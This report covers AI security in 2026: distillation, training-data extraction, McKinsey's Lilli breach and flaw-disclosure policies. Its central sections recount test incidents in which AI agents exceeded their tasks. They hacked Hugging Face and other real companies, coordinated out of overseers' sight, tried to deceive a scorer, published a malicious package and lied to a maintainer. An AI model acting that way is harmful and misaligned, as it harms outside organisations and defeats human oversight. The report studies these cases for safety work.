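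US officials think the copying was decisive. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of distilling American models and called distillation the core of their development strategy, in a joint advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). Some of the advisory's details can't be right. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but those two models were released months after R1 came out in early 2025. Toner had judged in April that distillation helped Chinese companies somewhat but was unlikely to be the main reason they kept up, and pointed to their own research and other ways of acquiring secrets as further explanations.

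Settling the question would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied answers. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the data nor the hundreds of millions of dollars this would take. They can't check the developers' logs either. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that in July researchers complained of a lack of evidence for US claims that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by copying. The September advisory repeated the charge, saying that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

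The figures for Alibaba are also hard to interpret. Anthropic first accused operators linked to the company of conducting 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. In September it reported more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The longer period could explain some of the rise in exchanges, but not the lower number of accounts, unless the 3,500 figure covers only the peak. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

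### A copy without the safeguards

Distillation can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. A copier who wants a model that is better at programming collects thousands of the original's good answers about code. Few of these will be refusals, so the copy learns to program but learns little about refusing harmful requests, such as one for help attacking a hospital. Anthropic says such copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The copier could train new safeguards into the copy, but anyone could remove them if the copier published the weights.

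Anthropic's example is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that a US government centre assessed GLM-5.3 as the most capable at hacking of the models whose weights anyone can download, and found that it could build complete exploits. Anthropic says Z.ai took those abilities from leading American models while developing GLM-5.3. Z.ai did not immediately respond to the accusation. The assessment supports the worry about open weights whether or not the accusation is true, since it measured only what the model can do.

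The White House argued in an April memorandum that unauthorised copies appear to match the original on selected tests but lack its full performance. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking skills of the earlier GLM-5.1. Even an imperfect copy could be dangerous if it is good at the one task an attacker needs.

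The concern extends to dual-use in the legal sense. CNAS writes that a Chinese army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a firm on a system that runs on a DeepSeek model. A military user may not need a copy of a model. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded to Claude some of the requests sent to its Kimi models, including one linked to the Chinese army for an analysis of surveillance-camera footage.

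### Competition or theft

China's commerce ministry called the US accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Others agree that distillation is widely used, including by American companies. Toner notes that Google distils its large Gemini models into cheaper ones and that academics distil commercial models for research. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data.

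American developers also trained their models on other people's books and articles, often without permission. This makes it awkward for them to defend learning from published text as fair but call it theft when others learn from their models' text. US trade-secret law generally allows a carmaker to buy a rival's car and take it apart.

But the carmaker bought the car honestly, whereas the Chinese companies are accused of using false accounts, getting around a ban on access from China and breaking terms of service that forbid using the answers to build a competitor. Toner calls the last of these a breach of contract. She adds that recreating a rival's training data might count as improperly acquiring a trade secret, but courts have yet to settle this. "Theft" is therefore a poor word for learning from a model's answers, though the companies may still have cheated to get them. A copy without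 safeguards is just as much a security risk if its maker obtained every answer lawfully.

### Text that a model has memorised

Questioning a language model can also reveal pieces of its training data. The model can store a passage almost word for word if the passage appears many times in that data. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, it has about a 60 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of reproducing 50 tokens exactly. At 0.5 per token, typical of text that is only fairly predictable, the chance is about one in a thousand trillion. An exact match of that length is therefore strong evidence of memorisation.

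Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used this test in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). They found a kind of request that made ChatGPT stop behaving like an assistant and produce other text, which they compared with several terabytes of web pages. About $200 of queries yielded more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages, some with people's names and contact details. Fine-tuning had hidden the memorised text without removing it, which is why ChatGPT had seemed in ordinary use to have memorised little.

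In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover whole books from four commercial models. They tested whether each model would continue a short passage, then measured how much of the book it would produce in long, nearly exact stretches. For the first Harry Potter book, they recovered 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 without needing to bypass any safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8 per cent of a book after a jailbreak. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after about 4 per cent.

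The settings differed for each model, so these figures can't be used to rank them. Harry Potter is also a poor guide to other books, because fans and pirates have copied it all over the web. The danger to a private person is the rarer case where a model has memorised their phone number or medical note, which no one would know to look for. Unlike distillation, this kind of leak may take only one conversation.

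### What the defences cost

Limiting how often each account can ask questions would have hindered the operators Anthropic linked to Alibaba, who averaged about 43,000 exchanges per account if all the exchanges came from the 3,500 accounts. It would have done little against the accounts in the February report, which averaged 670 exchanges each. A tight limit also hinders honest companies whose software sends requests all day.

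Developers can make copying harder by giving less detailed answers. The spam filter could return only "spam" or "not spam", which would show a copier which side of the line an email falls on but give them no equation. Tramèr and colleagues found that they could still copy such models by asking more questions. Honest customers also lose the probability, which they may need to decide which emails a person should check. Developers of language models can similarly hide the model's reasoning. Google did this with Gemini, probably for fear of distillation, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, although prominent early research had been built on that reasoning.

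Anthropic has concentrated on protecting Claude's reasoning. In October it announced that new measures had left copiers with about 90 to 99 per cent less data (Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026)). It stops reasoning from moving between accounts, filters suspicious requests and bans accounts. The filters wrongly block fewer than 0.1 per cent of requests, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, but a service with 100 million honest requests a day could still block up to 100,000 of them. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that since 24 September Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests, including those of legitimate users, and that some developers have had to rewrite their software. Anthropic says it doesn't know how long the measures will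 hold.

The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers to make the answers less useful as training data. A customer wrongly suspected of copying would then get worse answers without knowing it.

None of these measures works well when copiers use genuine conversations. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent their own customers' live chats, some containing sensitive information, through Claude and trained on the replies, according to the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. Such requests lack the repetition that exposed the February campaigns. Tom's Hardware reports that companies also buy logs of other people's conversations through legitimate accounts, in which case the copier never contacts the service.

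Reducing memorisation requires changes before or during training. Developers can remove duplicates from the training data, since models mostly memorise text that appears repeatedly. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) found that this made models produce memorised text about ten times less often. However, searching trillions of tokens for near-copies takes a lot of computing, and models can still memorise a passage that appears only once.

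Differential privacy, in its basic form, guarantees mathematically that adding or removing one training record changes the probability of any outcome of training by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. The developer limits how far any one record can move the weights and adds random noise at each training step. The noise hides useful rare facts along with private ones. VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights that Google trained this way in 2025, performed about as well as models trained without differential privacy five years earlier.

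The guarantee also weakens when a record appears more than once. With ε = 2, the factor is about 7 for a single copy but e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, for ten copies, which is no meaningful protection. A developer who uses differential privacy therefore still has to remove duplicates.

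## AI agents that broke into real companies during tests

Most of the attacks described so far began with a person who wanted to misuse or fool a model. In July 2026, however, AI agents broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face without being asked to. Cyber Daily reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and compared it to the "agentic attacker" that the security industry had been forecasting. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own and that it had been testing how well they could hack.

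The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent gets a program with a specified vulnerability and has to write an exploit that retrieves a "flag", secret data that proves the exploit worked. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. From 7 July, it started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access.

Two staff members from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety research group Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had found a way to leave each other messages on a shared service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of the agents joined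 the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of those involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### An attack that could not raise anyone's score

Within hours of setting up their message board, and before they attacked anyone, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without solving it. But they had also read the published paper on ExploitGym, and concluded from it that an automated scorer would check each agent's record and reject any flag not obtained through the specified vulnerability. They therefore looked for ways to deceive the scorer.

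On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them for the other agents. Many agents were looking for any records of earlier test runs at Hugging Face that would show how the scoring worked. By 12 July the agents had run their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Early that day, many of them, including the main coordinators, stopped running for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

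OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent got its flag. Any agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag, so the attack didn't improve the score, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges.

OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, whereas METR thinks they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. METR had a language model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The labels showed an interest in the scorer in 97 agents and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89, so most showed both. METR did not check these labels in detail, but its interpretation fits with the agents already having the flags.

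The trouble seems to have started with impossible tasks. According to METR, ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified vulnerability. OpenAI identified 198 of the 898 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

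Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, but over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours joined in. Their scruples could be selective. When one agent asked whether it might email the owner of a private dataset to request access, another forbade it because it would mean manipulating a real person. The first agent obeyed, but the hacking continued. METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

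OpenAI set the dates that METR could investigate and could remove non-public information from the published report. The transcripts, about 1,300 in all, were too long for three people to read, so METR left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model whose agents had taken part in the attack. In one case, the model failed to make clear that an agent had disguised malicious code as a routine change. METR noticed that omission but expects that it missed other errors. On the forum LessWrong, a reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and asked for the kind of access that air-accident investigators get.

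### Claude on the open internet

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August and disclosed it in September. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

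All four incidents happened in test environments built by Irregular, the company that later assessed GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic told each model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a secret in the systems of a fictional company. When it got stuck, it looked for anything else belonging to that company and found a real company with almost the same name. It attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer and other production data. In all four runs, it recognised in its reasoning that the site was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

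Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it before PyPI removed it about an hour later. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages, and Mythos 5 used credentials that the scanner leaked to enter the company's database. Early in the run, the model had written that doing this on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then wrongly concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026.

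An internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It then scanned about 9,000 other addresses, assumed some of the machines it found were other competitors' targets, and broke into them. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the task eight times, but the command for doing so did not work. It eventually broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information.

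Meta had the same problem with the same supplier. Its model Muse Spark 1.1 entered another company's systems and changed them, according to Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular told Reuters the environment had the "exact same" fault that Anthropic had disclosed, and that the incident involved no sophisticated hacking. In September Google confirmed that its models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) puts the number at three.

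In Anthropic's cases, each model worked alone, used basic methods and got out of the test environment through a connection that was already open. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together and used previously unknown flaws to get out.

### A British test with the internet switched on

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in an environment that worked largely as intended. Its staff ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new simulated network with an existing one. They gave the agents internet access so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

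In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting harm, though it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

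Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in their 44 runs. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website that later agents found and used.

The agents' instructions probably contributed to their behavior. In some runs on the new network, the wording mistakenly made the task look impossible by the intended route. A reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) quotes the prompt as also telling agents not to give up if their first approach failed. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI had not told the agents what they were not allowed to do online. But some agents behaved the same way when their instructions were correct and the task was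 solvable.

### What each cause explains

Claude and Muse Spark reached real companies because their test environments were wrongly connected. In the OpenAI case, the agents instead broke through controls that OpenAI had tested, and in the AISI case, the connection was deliberate.

Opus 4.7 attacked that particular company because of the matching name, which a test designer could have avoided by checking whether the name was in use. The match does not explain why the model continued after identifying the business as real. When Anthropic questioned the model at points during the attack, 89 per cent of its answers said that the company was real and 75 per cent said that the model had permission. When asked who had given that permission, the model answered every time that it had none.

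Exposed credentials and weak passwords made several of the break-ins easier. The victims could have prevented these weaknesses, and a human attacker could have exploited them too.

The hardest cause to fix is that some models discounted signs that their surroundings were real. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the PyPI run separately, and they judged 79 per cent of the results to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model's reasoning clearly reached that conclusion for only about 1 per cent. The model could recognise the evidence, but once it had decided that it was in a simulation, it interpreted nearly everything as part of the simulation. A monitoring program that Anthropic tested afterwards read the model's reasoning, also accepted that the run was a simulation, and raised no alarm.

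### Harm without an attacker

A conventional program follows its code unless an intruder takes control of it. Administrators let a backup program read every file in a company because its code only copies files. If it starts deleting them, either a programmer made a mistake or an intruder has taken control, so investigators know what to look for.

An agent's operator supplies a goal and some tools, and the model works out the steps. The team testing OpenAI's agents gave them a permitted goal, and the agents came up with the break-in themselves. No outsider directed them, as the amateur in the OALABS case directed his agent, or planted text for them to read, as in EchoLeak.

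This undermines access rules, which usually specify who may use a system but not why. OpenAI let its agents use an internal service so that they could install software. METR found that the permissions needed for installing software were also enough for leaving messages. That would not have mattered with an ordinary installer, because it would not have used the permissions to leave messages. Credentials have the same weakness. Hugging Face's servers can use them to identify which account a request comes from, but not what the holder is trying to achieve.

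Companies give employees broad permissions too, and rely on contracts, the law and common sense to prevent abuse. Preventing abuse by an agent depends in large part on its training and instructions. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with a reminder to leave all systems outside the task alone. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next step, and in 40 per cent when it came three steps earlier. Software could repeat the reminder at each of the nearly 2,000 steps in a run, but a model that continues despite it one time in ten would still be unsafe.

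Agents may also accept permission from one another. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because running code on Hugging Face's systems seemed unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. A rule that requires approval for risky steps works only if the agent can tell who is entitled to give it.

Behaviour that is rare in a single agent becomes likely to occur at least once when many agents run. If each of 10,000 agents independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of its test environment, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 per cent. One success may be enough. At Hugging Face, one agent found the credentials, and hundreds of others then had them.

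### Misconfiguration or misaligned behaviour

In July, Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. The models had been told that nothing was real, and realistic-looking targets are normal in such tests. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, a commentary from the security company Sophos, likewise treats the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as failures of containment that long-established security practice could address. The strongest evidence for this view is that a mistake by one supplier, Irregular, was behind all of Anthropic's incidents and Meta's. If Irregular's environments had been sealed, those incidents would not have reached any outside company.

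By September Anthropic had changed its mind. It now attributes the incidents partly to two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning and recklessness (a willingness to do harm to finish a task). It also says it should not have inferred what Claude believed from what Claude wrote.

Experiments that held the situation constant and changed the model support the later view. Anthropic took the record of the PyPI run up to the point where Mythos 5 chose its plan and had different models choose the next step. Mythos 5 held back about 23 per cent of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 did so every time. If the environment alone explained the behaviour, the two models should have acted alike. But the improvement was uneven. At the point where the research model began attacking its neighbours, Opus 5 almost never held back. In a full simulation of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action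 in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 per cent.

Changing the test conditions also made a large difference. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty, and the model gave up every time within four steps of losing its target. OpenAI found that its model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT's software and standing instructions. These results suggest that test designers can prevent much of the behaviour with little effort, by letting models stop and telling them what is off limits.

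The misconfiguration explains how the agents reached real systems, but not what they did there. In the Anthropic and Meta cases, it was probably enough to determine whether anyone was harmed. It is a much weaker explanation for the OpenAI case, where the agents wrote that they were exceeding their task and kept going, and for the AISI case, where the agent lied to a maintainer over a connection it was allowed to use. Those two cases also matter more for ordinary companies, because a test can run on a sealed network, but a customer who buys an agent to book travel or maintain software has to let it reach other people's systems.

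Most of this evidence comes from developers judging their own models, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in concluding that its newer models behave better. Anthropic has agreed to an outside investigation by METR, with access to its staff and transcripts. METR wants such investigations to become routine and had already documented dozens of lesser-known incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

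### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The state has yet to prove this in court.

In its own account, given in August before the suit, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" that "should never have occurred" and admitted that it had not applied its usual monitoring to the test. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. It has since required such monitoring for tests of its most capable models, and it put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. In its defence, it says it had tested the isolated environment and the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew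 about.

The dates in OpenAI's account will probably matter to the claim that the attack was foreseeable. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the shared service and caused an outage. Security staff rebuilt the service, which wiped the messages, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the people in charge of that response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Knowing that agents leave each other notes is quite different from predicting that they will attack another company, but it was a reason to read the notes before starting tens of thousands more agents.

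## An old kind of flaw in McKinsey's AI platform

A few months before AI agents escaped from their tests in July 2026, the security start-up CodeWall deliberately aimed an agent at the consultancy McKinsey. In *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, published on 9 March, CodeWall announced that its agent had gained full access to the production database of Lilli, McKinsey's internal AI platform, within two hours. The agent got in through SQL injection, a type of flaw that programmers have known about since the 1990s.

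Lilli answers questions using McKinsey's research and documents. More than 70 per cent of the firm's roughly 43,000 staff use it, sending over 500,000 prompts a month. Paul Price, CodeWall's founder, had asked a model to pick well-known organisations that publish rules for reporting flaws, and it suggested McKinsey.

### Through the field names

The agent started with only a domain name. It found public documentation for more than 200 addresses where other programs could send requests to Lilli. Twenty-two of them did not require a login, and one of those saved users' searches in the database.

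A request of this kind consists of field names and values, for example `{"surname": "Smith"}`. Lilli's programmers had protected the values with placeholders, the standard repair for SQL injection, but their code pasted the field names straight into the command. In simplified form, it built

`INSERT INTO searches (surname) VALUES (?)`

and supplied "Smith" separately. Anyone who sent a piece of SQL in place of the word "surname" could therefore change the command. As D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, points out, placeholders do not protect the names of columns as they protect values. Programmers can instead accept only field names from a fixed list.

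The database's error messages repeated the field names the agent had sent, which showed that the names were reaching the command. After fifteen attempts, each guided by the previous error message, the agent was receiving live data. Price told The Stack that the attack had cost $20 in tokens, and that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years. CodeWall also tried a widely used free scanner, which missed it too. In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform*, the security analyst Edward Kiledjian (2026) explains that most testing tools vary the values in a request but not the field names.

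### What the agent could reach and what it read

CodeWall says that 46.5 million chat messages, 57,000 user accounts, 728,000 files and 3.68 million passages from McKinsey's research were accessible. It emailed McKinsey on 1 March, and McKinsey closed the unprotected addresses the next day. McKinsey (2026) publicly confirmed the vulnerability and said that an investigation supported by an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that the researcher, or any other unauthorised person, had accessed client data or clients' confidential information.

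Both accounts can be true, because CodeWall describes what its agent could reach and McKinsey describes what people accessed. Kiledjian criticises CodeWall for blurring the difference between data its agent could have reached, data it read and data it took. An agent can get a count of 46.5 million messages from a database without reading any of them, and CodeWall published no screenshots or attack code to show how many its agent had read. Kiledjian also doubts the two-hour claim, since this kind of injection usually extracts data slowly, in small pieces. According to the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, a person close to McKinsey said that the firm stored the files separately and that they were "never at risk", which would mean that the agent saw only their names.

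McKinsey's statement is also narrow, covering client information but not the staff's own messages and accounts. Its finding of "no evidence" is only as reliable as the logs the investigators had, but the AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data* (2026) says outright that no client data was compromised.

CodeWall had a reason to play up its finding, because it sells this kind of testing and its post ends by asking for customers. Price was its only employee at the time. A month later he reported that the agent had taken 18 minutes to get a foothold in Pyxis, an AI platform at McKinsey's rival Bain (CodeWall, *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform*). Bain disputed his account of how serious the problem was.

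Price regards McKinsey's published policy on reporting flaws as permission to test. Kiledjian replies that such a policy does not automatically cover a production database, and that nine days between discovery and publication left little time to check whether anyone else had already used the flaw. Price says McKinsey's staff corrected his post and agreed to the publication date. If so, the complaint about haste applies to McKinsey as well as to Price's company.

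### Rewriting the assistant's instructions

Lilli's system prompts, its standing instructions, were in the same database. According to CodeWall, the agent could write to the database as well as read it, so an attacker could have replaced those instructions with a single command. CodeWall does not claim to have changed any. An attacker could, for example, have instructed Lilli to play down the risks of a certain kind of takeover, and every consultant who asked about one would have received the altered advice. McKinsey's programmers would not have seen any change in the code.

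Intruders have long been able to change how a program behaves by editing its database. If an online shop keeps its prices there, a thief can lower them. A changed instruction to an AI model is harder to catch than a wrong price, which is one number that staff can check, because the instruction can affect answers on any subject and each answer still looks like ordinary advice. As D'Angelo notes, the attacker doesn't have to trick the model, because it takes its instructions from the place where its operators put them.

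CodeWall also wrote that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian calls this too absolute, because a company can log changes to its database and keep earlier versions of its prompts. An administrator with a saved copy could also find and undo the change, just as they could with an altered tokenizer file.

### Where attacks on AI systems begin

Kiledjian and D'Angelo both classify the case as a failure of ordinary application security that happened to affect an AI system. If most attacks on AI are like this one, companies need to apply existing security practices properly more than they need new ones.

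IBM's annual study of data breaches gives this view some support. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. They came from 17 industries and 16 countries and regions, according to ASIS's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*. More than 20 per cent reported a breach aimed at AI models or applications. The most common causes of these were compromised interfaces, connected applications or plug-ins (27 per cent) and misconfigured cloud services (27 per cent), as IBM (2026) reports. A year earlier, supply-chain compromises, a category that also includes interfaces and plug-ins, had led the list with 30 per cent, according to ASIS's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*. (The next section covers IBM's figures on how organisations govern their AI.)

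Twenty per cent of 602 is about 120 organisations, so each of the two leading causes accounts for only about 33 of them. The survey may also miss some attacks on models, because a security team that knows how to look for a misconfigured cloud service may not notice a customer using a model's normal answers to copy it.

However, IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that the most expensive incidents involving AI were model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers, and prompt injection. They cost an average of $6.07 million and $5.89 million respectively, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. The causes and types of incident can overlap, since an injected instruction may arrive through a compromised plug-in. Securing the plug-in would stop that attack, but the model would still be open to injection by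 another route.

### What AI companies accept as a vulnerability

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI companies deal with reports of flaws in their products. They took the companies from the product lists of Gartner, a market-research firm, and searched for each one's disclosure policy, which tells outsiders how to report flaws, or its bug bounty, which also pays them for doing so. They found no way to report a flaw at 96 companies (36 per cent). Only 48 (18 per cent) mentioned AI vulnerabilities.

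The policies that went into detail treated some kinds of flaw very differently from others:

| Kind of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Failures of authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (made-up statements) | 1 | 6 |

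The counts are small, but companies clearly prefer reports of a broken security rule to reports that a model said something it shouldn't. Meta excludes problems that people cannot consistently reproduce, and OpenAI excludes some because it cannot fix them directly. Google rejects jailbreaks partly on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session. That is fair if the model merely insults the user, but a model that helps the user break into a hospital harms other people.

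The exclusions cover much of what the public complains about. Piao and colleagues also looked at about 320 publicly reported incidents involving companies in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 per cent of them, yet only 5 per cent of the companies accept reports of such problems. The incident database relies heavily on press coverage, which probably inflates the 41 per cent. A false statement makes an easier news story than a flaw that a company quietly repaired.

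### Whether AI vulnerabilities are special

People who think AI vulnerabilities need no special treatment judge a flaw by its result. If a flaw leaks customers' data, they argue, the company should repair it whether the attacker used SQL injection or prompt injection. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, doesn't mention AI in its policy but has still patched a prompt injection that let attackers run their own code. Of the 33 bug bounties with public prices for AI flaws, 20 use the same price list as for other flaws.

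Piao and colleagues suggest that most companies take this view, since 82 per cent have no policy specific to AI. But that figure includes the 96 companies with no reporting channel, whose lack of an AI policy is not evidence of how they regard AI flaws.

People who think AI vulnerabilities are different point to their cause, which is often what the model has learned rather than its code. Some companies have a separate address for reports of these vulnerabilities, and Piao and colleagues speculate that data scientists, rather than software engineers, may handle them.

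The harm a flaw can do is a good guide to whether a report of it deserves attention, so the flaw in Lilli is as serious as a prompt injection that leaks the same messages. The cause matters more once the company has accepted the report and has to fix the flaw. McKinsey could close its flaw within a day, but a company whose model follows planted instructions may only be able to make the attack rarer or less harmful.

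### A flaw without a patch

Suppose a tester finds that a company's assistant will explain how to make a poison if asked to write the explanation as a scene in a play. For a conventional flaw, a CVE record would identify the product and the affected versions, and the maker would release a fix. But the company may have fine-tuned another developer's model, so the tester may not know whether to tell the company or the developer. Other assistants built on the same model may refuse the request. If the company keeps retraining its model on new data, the behaviour may disappear before anyone investigates it, and later return.

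The company may also deny that there is a flaw, and the CVE system generally lets a product's owner decide. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, give the example of someone who wears sunglasses to make it harder for a face-recognition system to identify them. This could count as an attack or as something the system's makers should have expected.

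Because retraining may not remove the behaviour, a company may keep using a model with a known weakness and try to limit the damage. Researchers then have no patch to wait for before they publish. Musser and colleagues describe a July 2022 workshop, held by CSET and Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center, where participants disagreed about disclosing such weaknesses and did not settle the question. One participant wanted more secrecy, because publication helps attackers when users have no patch to install. Another wanted users to know early so that they could protect themselves.

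In September 2022, Musser and colleagues knew of only one CVE entry for a vulnerability in a machine-learning model. It concerned an email filter from the security company Proofpoint. Attackers could copy the filter by querying it, then use the copy to work out how to get spam through. EchoLeak later received a CVE number too, but that attack used a particular route through one Microsoft product, and the route included conventional flaws that the company could repair.

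### Adapting the old system

The workshop's participants nevertheless advised against building a separate system for AI. They thought CVE numbers and the usual practice of private reporting were broad enough for many AI flaws, if security staff worked with machine-learning specialists to adapt them. Retraining or hiring would be necessary because the two groups have different skills.

They also wanted companies to consider security throughout a model's development and to share reports of attacks in a trusted forum, since companies that noticed an attack rarely told anyone. They said governments should fund free security tools and provide facilities for testing models. One participant said that adding a model to a product takes "two lines of code", while adding defences can take hundreds. The participants opposed new laws against hacking AI for the time being. The main US anti-hacking law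 depends largely on unauthorised access, which many attacks on models don't require, but they feared that a new law would be too broad and expected other existing laws to cover most malicious attacks.

Individual companies have since done much of this adapting. Of those that Piao and colleagues studied, seven changed their policies on AI flaws in 2023, at least 20 in 2024, and more than 15 in the first eight months of 2025. Microsoft now has a separate severity scale for AI flaws, and Anthropic has extended its bug bounty to failures of its models' safeguards. HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which run bug bounties for other companies, have added categories for flaws in language models. Researchers can therefore report these flaws to a company whose own policy doesn't mention AI, though the company may still reject the report.

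Sharing what these reports reveal has proved harder. In February 2025, a security expert interviewed by Fortune (2025) was still calling for AI versions of the established programmes companies use to disclose, share and fix flaws. The small, volunteer-run AI Vulnerability Database has not filled that gap. Piao and colleagues also want companies that build on another developer's model to forward reports to that developer or say which model they use so that researchers can report flaws directly.

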